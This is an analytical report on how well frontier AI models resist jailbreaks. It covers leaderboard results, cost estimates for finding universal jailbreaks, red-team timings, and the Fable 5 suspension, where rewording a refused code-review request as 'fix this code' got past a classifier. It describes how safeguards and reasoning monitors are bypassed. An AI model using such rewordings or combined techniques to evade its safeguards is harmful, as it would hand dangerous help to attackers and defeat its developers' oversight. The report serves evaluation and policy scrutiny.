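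The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, even a perfect jailbreak would usually score below 75%. Some of the good results in biology could be due to grading errors. Those errors can't explain all of them, because ten jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3, still reached 75% in biology.

Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect the comparison between models. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because all the real jailbreaks in the labelled sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The sample also included 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the second look the team counted none of them as jailbreaks. That is a good sign for those two models, but it means the sample can't be used to estimate how often the grader would miss a real jailbreak from either one.

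### Two models failed and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Experience therefore made each attempt 12 times as likely to succeed on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini.

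The expert doesn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness, though. The expert's combinations did well in the same fields as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets' average success rates across ten pairs of model and field. The expert's jailbreaks were also easier to reuse. Most random ones were universal in a single field, while many of the expert's were universal in three or more. According to Gleave, the most versatile covered four.

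*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, overstates the result by describing a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Gemini held in biology too. The test without jailbreaks offers a likely reason, because FAR.AI recorded how often each company's system rejected a request before the model had written anything. These figures are averages over the technical and the openly harmful requests:

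| Field | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Google and SpaceXAI seem to have put a strong outer filter on biology but relied on the models' own refusals in most other fields, which is where the jailbreaks worked.

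Safeguards other than an outer filter can also stop jailbreaks. OpenAI's system let almost every plain chemistry request through to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet none of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak in chemistry. Another safeguard must have stopped them, such as refusal training or a check on the model's reasoning or answer. An outer filter is not always enough. SpaceXAI's system rejected 39% of the plain chemistry requests, but FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for Grok in chemistry.

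Fable 5's 100% scores also call for some caution, because FAR.AI did not test harmless requests. A system that refused everything would have scored 100% too.

The study also covered three older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks in either set, so the good results for Anthropic and OpenAI aren't limited to a single release. SpaceXAI's results are more mixed. In biology, the expert set contained ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall.

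The reasoning settings favoured the models that failed, Grok and Gemini. Both ran at their highest setting throughout, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium setting in the first stage. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chance to detect the trick and a monitor has more text to check.

### How the dollar figures work

FAR.AI calculated the figures for Grok and Gemini by dividing what it spent on running the random combinations by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Working backwards from those figures gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

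A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten near-copies of the same idea are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first reliable one. In simplified form, the expected cost is:

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before a success × a correction for near-copies

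The imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Otherwise the attacker goes on to 103 requests, roughly the number needed to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

For example, suppose that an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of combinations pass the first check and 2% are universal. Each combination then takes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts. The attacker tests about 50 combinations to find a universal one, which costs about $64. If the successful combinations overlap so much that they represent only half as many distinct ideas, the estimate doubles to about $128.

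With FAR.AI's real data, this method gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the field and excluding biology. The models stay in the same order, as they did when the team varied the assumptions, but the order of the fields is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest field in the announcement, at $24, but the most expensive of the four fields where Grok failed in the modelled version. FAR.AI's data therefore don't show where Grok is weakest.

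For models with no successes, the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI used the highest success rate that its failed search could not rule out with 95% confidence. This gave $14,200 for every pairing of model and field without a universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology. The figure mainly reflects how long FAR.AI searched, and is weak evidence of how strong a particular model's safeguards are. A search ten times as long that still found nothing would have given a figure about ten times as high. The figure is also a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

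The "over a hundredfold" gap in the announcement comes from comparing results from the two methods. If we use only the modelled costs, the median for Grok is $164 and the gap is still at least 87-fold.

Both methods count only what the developer charges for using the model. They leave out staff time and any accounts the attacker loses, although the first stage alone involved sending 60,000 prompts to each model.

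### What zero successes in 1,000 can rule out

Finding no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 in 1,000 independent random draws is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 0.3% of all possible combinations being universal jailbreaks. If a fraction p of the combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them in every draw would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of draws.

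FAR.AI's result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 working jailbreaks built from the same 67 techniques, since the upper limit is 0.3% of 100 million combinations.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the draws represent the whole space. FAR.AI gave each core strategy an equal share of the draws, so the 0.3% strictly applies to combinations drawn that way. It applies to the whole space only if the strategies have about the same number of combinations or work about equally often. Each strategy also got only about 43 draws, so a strategy with no successes could still have a success rate of nearly 7%.

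The estimate also assumes that the grader recognises any universal jailbreak tested. If it recognised only half of them, the limit would double to 0.6%, or 600,000 combinations. This is a serious possibility, because the threshold is 75% and the grader misses about a quarter of the real successes. Finally, the estimate applies only while the model and its filters stay the same. If a developer retrains a classifier the following week, the estimate no longer applies.

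The expert's 500 combinations can't go into this calculation because they aren't a random sample, but they are still useful evidence. More than three-quarters of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok and none were for Claude or GPT, so if working combinations exist for those two models, they are not among the first an experienced person would try.

### What the test left out

FAR.AI tested only static jailbreaks. Gleave said the aim was to set a minimum standard that any model should meet. He did not present Claude and GPT as unbreakable. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards.

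The test covered only chat answers, so it provides little evidence about how a model behaves when working as an agent inside someone's computer system. The team also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so some replies counted as jailbreaks may have been confidently wrong. The human labellers were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and looked for answers specific enough for a specialist to assess.

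FAR.AI also held back some of the attacks it knows, and the catalogue was not meant to be complete. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. That criticism is fair, since the study does not grade jailbreaks by severity. But the requests were about weapons and cyberattacks, and a technique counted only if it worked across most of a field.

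The results come from two separate weeks of testing, which began on June 29 and July 13. All four companies have since released newer models, so the July figures are not their current scores. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out. Gray Swan has tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's ranking, lists Grok 4.7 third.

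### Is the gap a matter of investment?

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the catalogue's jailbreaks can reliably get usable help from the model in the five fields. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. A model that fails has weaknesses its competitors have already fixed, but passing does not prove that a model is secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need the closest testing.

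When a standard uses a fixed list of attacks, developers can train their models against the list without making them much safer in general. FAR.AI responsibly gave the affected companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the problems, but a later pass on the same attacks would therefore be weaker evidence than a pass in July. The planned regular revisions to the standard should help, provided they include attacks the developers haven't seen.

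FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". Every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. The companies whose models resisted the jailbreaks had been working on the problem for longer. Anthropic introduced its layered classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

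The biology results support this conclusion. Google's and SpaceXAI's safeguards both held in biology, so the companies can evidently build effective ones when they make a field a priority. The number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5. Gleave also said that one developer told FAR.AI that fixing a severe universal jailbreak was not on its roadmap, while another treated a similar one as an emergency.

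But biology may be easier to protect. Gleave himself said that it has a clearer line between harmful and harmless requests. In chemistry, international conventions already list the weapons agents, and the sensitive information is how to make them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry. In cybersecurity, some malicious software closely resembles normal system software. AI companies also earn much of their money from programming, so they can't afford to block it broadly. Google and SpaceXAI couldn't just copy their biology filters into the other fields.

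FAR.AI had no data on what the companies spent, and four companies are too few to separate the effect of spending from that of skill, experience or willingness to annoy customers. Still, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held in all five fields, including the difficult ones, so current methods can stop these static jailbreaks. It is reasonable to call this "a choice" if the choice includes how much legitimate work to block as well as how much to spend.

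### Will attackers move to the weakest model?

The title of FAR.AI's announcement says that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model". The argument is that attackers refused by one model will try another. Some will give up, and others will attract enough attention for a developer's security staff to catch them, but the rest will find a model that helps. Excellent safeguards at two companies therefore do little to protect the public if a third company's model is just as useful and costs $58 to break.

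The study did not observe attackers, so it can't show how often they switch. Some evidence suggests they are persistent. Gleave pointed to University of Cambridge research on the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram, whose members used language models to help with explosives and trained one another to jailbreak the models.

"Weakest" needs a qualification, though, because the most capable model the attacker can get past is the one that matters. The argument applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they were flagship models in July, much more capable than an ordinary chatbot from a few years earlier.

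Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to models whose weights anyone can download, most of which come from China. FAR.AI tests each leading model of this kind and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. In *Security Stress Test*, low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, almost every time. FAR.AI left these models out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

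To build FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro draft most of the harmful requests. They then collected ten of its replies to each request, discarded those that didn't comply, and turned the rest into the grader's checklists. So a downloadable model was already answering requests like these before anyone tested Grok or Gemini. Nobody checked whether those answers were accurate, and a flagship model may well give better ones. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore protect the public only from harmful help that those models can give and more easily jailbroken models can't.

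## Do other tests, and tests of later models, agree?

Other tests mostly support FAR.AI's main finding that simple jailbreaks defeat some developers' models but not others'. They also show that specialists with a few hours or days get further than ready-made jailbreaks, even against well-defended models. A newer model isn't always better protected than its predecessor. Jailbreak resistance fell in GPT-6.2, OpenAI's flagship of November 2026, and OpenAI had to adjust the model.

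### One jailbreak, 23 models

In September 2026, an independent researcher published results from testing one reusable jailbreak on 23 models from seven developers. The researcher had found the jailbreak by accident a year earlier while generating training data for monitors that detect misbehaving AI agents. It combines techniques that were all already public, and it took two or three hours to get the combination working reliably on one model. The researcher has kept the prompt private.

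The test used 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Each model received every request on its own and then inside the jailbreak. Where possible, the researcher ran the test both with reasoning off (or at its lowest setting) and with reasoning set to high. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored how specific and convincing each harmful answer was, from 0 to 1. Only a score of 1 counted as a successful attack, so partial answers counted in the model's favour.

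The jailbreak succeeded on 84–100% of requests to the nine most vulnerable models. The models with rates near 100% included every DeepSeek model tested and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, all of which anyone can download. Only four models never gave a fully harmful answer to a jailbroken request: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

Anthropic and Meta also made some of the models that did worst. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, failed on every request. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no outer safeguards and complied almost every time. Meta's Muse Spark, by contrast, returned an empty reply to 114 of the 179 jailbroken requests with reasoning off, and to all 179 with reasoning on. An empty reply suggests that a filter outside the model blocked the request. Because every reply was empty once reasoning was on, the researcher thinks Meta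 is probably monitoring the reasoning as well.

Haiku 4.5 did just as well without returning any empty replies. Its refusal training alone may have stopped this jailbreak, but an outer safeguard could also have helped, because some filters send a short refusal instead of an empty reply.

With Opus 4.6, the jailbreak did worse than asking directly. The model answered 15 of the direct requests, nearly always adding that the information was already public, but none of the jailbroken ones. A jailbreak prompt can also alert the model to an attack. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in its written reasoning at least 86% of the time. It answered about 20% of the requests with reasoning off and none with reasoning on. For its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, turning reasoning on cut the success rate from 99% to 24%.

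Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less safe, raising the jailbreak's success rate from 92% to 99%. Judging by the available summaries of their reasoning, the Gemini 2.5 models complied with the jailbreak immediately and used the extra reasoning to write a more detailed harmful answer. Reasoning helped the later Gemini models resist, but not enough to make them safe.

Across all runs, cyber requests succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 37% for the other fields combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests (90%) with reasoning off and 19 (66%) with it on. Under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, the same prompt would count as a universal jailbreak for cyber with reasoning off but not with it on.

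Grok 4.5 gave the researcher only one harmful answer, a partly complete reply to a cyber request, but FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the same model. These results seem to contradict each other, but a model can block one prompt and still be vulnerable to many others, which a test of a single prompt can't detect. In autumn 2025, the researcher had found Grok 4 to be one of the easiest models to jailbreak. SpaceXAI may have fixed this particular weakness, because the researcher began reporting the jailbreak to developers in September 2025, but the researcher had no confirmation of a fix.

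Anthropic could likewise have trained its models against this one prompt, but that is less likely to explain its results, because none of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

A biologist at SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, read some of the harmful biology answers from Gemini and Grok models. Some instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the answers contained extensive, usable detail on high-risk topics. FAR.AI did not have specialists check the answers in its own study, so the biologist's review is useful evidence that jailbroken models can give real help.

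### How long specialists need

Ready-made jailbreaks show what an attacker can do with little effort, while the UK AI Security Institute records how long its specialists take to break a model. Davies gave some of these times in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk. His team defines a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently gets accurate, harmful help with a process that takes many exchanges with the model.

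The team took about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. That roughly 40-fold increase doesn't mean that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. Davies did not name the two models, and results differ between developers. Among the latest models from different companies, some took the team about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The first model's time was also short because the team already knew a public attack that worked on it.

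In another way, the comparison understates the progress. Davies said his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders improve, so the second model probably faced better attackers than the first. He called time a rough measure and said the team was working on better ones.

The type of harm mattered about as much as the model. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Davies attributes the gap to the work companies put into guarding against a few kinds of misuse. A company can therefore report strong safeguards in its system card while people post shocking output from the same model soon after its release.

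General capability made much less difference. The institute ran a red-teaming competition with Gray Swan and compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the trend was weak. Davies mainly credits classifiers and targeted training for the improvement. He said some people had once expected models to become smart enough to see through jailbreaks by themselves, but he has not seen that become the main cause.

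His team had still jailbroken every model it had tried. He expected attacks to become more complex as safeguards improved, and thought developers were far from stopping determined attackers.

The institute's 2026 test of Fable 5 suggests that the best-defended models have become even harder to break. After more than two days, its red-teamers had no reliable way to get the model through a long malicious task. Their partial success would probably not count as a universal jailbreak under the definition in Davies's talk. The result is only loosely comparable with the seven-hour figure, because Davies didn't say which field of harm the seven-hour test covered.

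Automated attacks also do better when they can adapt to the model's replies. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, with hundreds of thousands of attempts in total. Three AI judges rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most successes came from adaptive attacks, and the strongest of these got past Opus 4.8's safeguards on about 11% of requests.

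This fits FAR.AI's finding that static jailbreaks fail against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but also shows how much testing only static jailbreaks can miss. The result for Opus 4.8 also matters for Fable 5, because cyber requests blocked on Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8.

### The models of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI reported that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore did not refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

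The 59% is surprisingly low for a model that withstood all of FAR.AI's combinations. One likely reason is that the two tests measured different safeguards. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better refusal training, which suggests that its test measured the model's own refusals. FAR.AI tested the model together with its outer safeguards.

The choice of jailbreaks may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds of testing. If its test set contains many of these, older models will do badly on it. A new model's improvement would then be partly due to OpenAI fixing known weaknesses, and would be weaker evidence of how the model handles jailbreaks nobody has tried yet. But OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks on Astra before its release.

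Two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, became available to ChatGPT's users on October 7. Both resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's system card. This held at every level of attacker effort OpenAI tested. GPT-6 Sol's safety score rose from 0.954 to 0.980 on the most serious biological and chemical requests and from 0.945 to 0.971 on dual-use requests, roughly halving the gap to a perfect score on both. In cybersecurity, the new models' safety scores were about the same as those of GPT-5.6.

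OpenAI found that its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were easier to jailbreak than earlier ones. It launched them on November 17, the same day it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as saying that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries (which high-risk requests they refuse) "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz welcomed the openness but described the problem as only "partly mitigated".

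Making a model refuse more kinds of request can compensate for some lost resistance to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak then has to overcome a refusal more often. It doesn't necessarily make the model better at recognising disguised requests, and it may block more legitimate work.

Outside testers found another weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model with different safeguards. In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the checks companies use to avoid making dangerous DNA. With the outer biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested the same way had refused all of them.

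These requests were undisguised, so the 2.1% measures ordinary refusals, not resistance to jailbreaks. The other responses were not all necessarily dangerous, because the model sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one before continuing. SecureBio warns, though, that such help could still carry over to harmful inputs.

SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, four days after it got access to the model. On November 6, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even with the classifiers off. The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request, so anyone testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. The weakness would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer.

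Anthropic's results for models after Fable 5 were also mixed. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this doesn't rule out less severe ones. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat app improved the model's behaviour, so it may respond differently through another company's software.

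### What Pliny the Liberator claimed

Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, a prolific jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on social media a way past its safeguards. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, described the method as a coordinated attack using several AI agents. Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Before the launch, the company had reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in its bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak.

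The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a jailbreak. An attack that gets an answer to a request in Fable 5's safety margin defeats a safeguard but produces nothing dangerous. To show that an attack gets dangerous help from Fable 5, Pliny would need to establish that the answer came from Fable 5, not from Opus 4.8 after a handover, and that it was harmful and correct.

Pliny's claim deserves some weight because an earlier jailbreak by Pliny worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But the claim is much weaker evidence than a test with a fixed set of requests and a stated threshold. And if the method relied on several coordinated agents, it was more elaborate than a simple prompt trick.

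### Why the reports seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different kinds of test. In each row below, the two results can both be true:

| What differs | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Field of harm | Davies's team needed about 5 hours to break one model for biological misuse | The team needed about 10 minutes to get other harmful content from the same model |
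| Attacker's skill | FAR.AI's 1,500 ready-made combinations included no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 | The UK institute's specialists got Fable 5 to answer single cyber questions within hours |
| Provider | The jailbreak in the 23-model test never fully worked on Claude Sonnet 5 | The same jailbreak worked nearly every time on DeepSeek's models |
| Success criterion | FAR.AI found no technique that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-5.6 Sol in any field | GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests |

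The rows overlap because two tests usually differ in more than one respect. In the last row, for example, OpenAI's test probably measured fewer safeguards as well as using a different criterion.

People also choose which results to publish. Those who find a striking failure have a reason to post it, but few post the attempts that a model refused. Companies have the opposite incentive and can emphasise the fields where their safeguards are strongest. Davies said that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and can look very hard in company papers.

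A model can respond differently to the same prompt depending on which account sends it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A red-teamer who has sent thousands of harmful requests may therefore face stricter safeguards than someone with a new account. Tests from a flagged account could make Astra look safer than it is against an attacker's first few attempts.

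## How serious was the bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Researchers at Amazon found that a small change of wording could get past a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, one of the best-defended AI models on the market. The model refused to review code for security flaws but agreed to fix the same code. This finding led the US government to restrict the model in June 2026, and it was offline for everyone three days after its release.

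The bypass looks minor judging by what the researchers got from the model, since weaker models could do the same work. But the published accounts don't show whether the same request would have worked on code with flaws that only Fable 5 can find, which is the case the government had most reason to fear.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that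 evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" but offered no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

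The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. The letter covered every foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m.

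Two weeks of negotiation followed. On June 26, the Commerce Department let a list of approved US organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls for everyone else, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described by the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new safety classifier.

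### What the researchers asked for

The fullest public description of the technique is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris. Anthropic had shared the researchers' paper with her privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". A model must find a flaw before repairing it, so an answer to the second request reveals much of the answer to the first. In several further manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

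When Anthropic announced the model's return, it described the results a little differently, saying that the method had led Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On the night of the suspension, it had mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same scripts. People often test a repair by running the attack to see whether it still works, and a script that does this is also attack code, even if its author wrote it for defence.

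Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, could write the one exploit demonstration. An attacker who used the Amazon technique to get these results would therefore have gained nothing from access to Fable 5.

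This is the best evidence that the bypass was harmless, but it has limits. Anthropic ran the tests itself while its flagship product was offline. It says only that the other models "could" do the work, not how often they succeeded or how much help they needed. The comparison also covers only the flaws in the Amazon report, which were either already public or planted by the researchers. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes a trial on code with a flaw that weaker models miss.

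### Why the government acted

Only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. The government thought the classifiers did not block access to those abilities well enough, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems*. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports the administration's reasoning that if researchers in the United States could get past the classifiers, foreign adversaries could too.

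On the day Amazon made its calls, news also spread in Washington that the director of the National Security Agency had said Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. *The Once and Future Fable 4* attributes that claim to a series of misunderstandings about a security exercise. Mythos had given the testers a lot of help, but some people, including some inside the government, overstated what it had done.

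Comparisons with weaker models did not address this worry. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they fell below the bar set by Mythos. Officials were concerned about what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed, and they saw the Amazon report as a sign that the safeguards could fail. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

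When three ordinary words get past a classifier within days of release, it is reasonable to ask what else would. But the government has given little public evidence that it had an answer when it issued the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), elsewhere in the department, handles such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required.

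According to Anthropic, the only source for this claim, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness was the reason for the order. Officials could still argue that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model as dangerous as Mythos.

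The administration reportedly went further and asked Anthropic to rule out jailbreaks altogether. According to *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026), WIRED reported that White House officials had made this a condition for approving the model. Park's summary is a weak source because it wrongly treats Fable as a model that Anthropic had never released, but it is consistent with an earlier Axios article that Willison quotes. Axios listed two ways to end the dispute: making the models impossible to jailbreak or, according to a source familiar with the administration's thinking, a change of attitude that left "everyone" feeling "safe, secure and happy".

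If the demand was real, the government dropped it. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic still said in its announcement that day that full robustness was probably impossible. Anthropic had argued on June 12 that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Test results support that argument, since specialists at the UK AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every model they had tried by the end of 2025.

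The public evidence would have justified asking for a quick fix but not taking the model away from all its users, at least if Anthropic and Moussouris have described the report accurately. Some critics of the order agreed with the government that powerful models may need controls. Senator Mark Warner, for example, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be right, but only through a transparent process with clear rules.

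### Was this a jailbreak or ordinary defensive work?

Anthropic called the technique a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" on June 12 and later placed it in its "minor" category. Moussouris argues that it wasn't a bypass at all. In her first post for Luta Security, she says that defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests".

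Moussouris is a strong witness on this point. She helped renegotiate an international export agreement whose first rules on hacking software had accidentally covered defenders' work, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose who to show the paper to. The dozens of specialists who signed an open letter supporting Fable 5's return had not read the paper, so their letter is weak evidence about what the Amazon researchers found, though it is good evidence about how defenders use such models.

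"Fix this code" was a jailbreak in the plain sense of the word, because Fable 5 refused one wording of the request but complied with another that produced much of the same information. Moussouris can still be right that the information was harmless, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests.

The safety margin means blocking some harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and dangerous requests score about 70 or more. The scores are unreliable, so a developer that blocked only requests above 70 would miss some dangerous ones. It might block everything above 50 instead, or everything above 30 for an unusually capable model. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's announcement illustrates the idea with a diagram.) A rewording that lowers a harmless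 request's score from 40 to 25 gets it past the classifier, and so does one that lowers a ransomware request's score from 90 to 25. An outsider sees a refusal turn into an answer in both cases, but only the second is dangerous.

Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This should catch more dangerous requests, but it also blocks more harmless ones, which users can then "jailbreak". A developer that blocks more cautiously may therefore receive more reports of bypasses.

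Everything then depends on which requests belong in the margin. In early July, after the model's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage, moving stolen data | Block |
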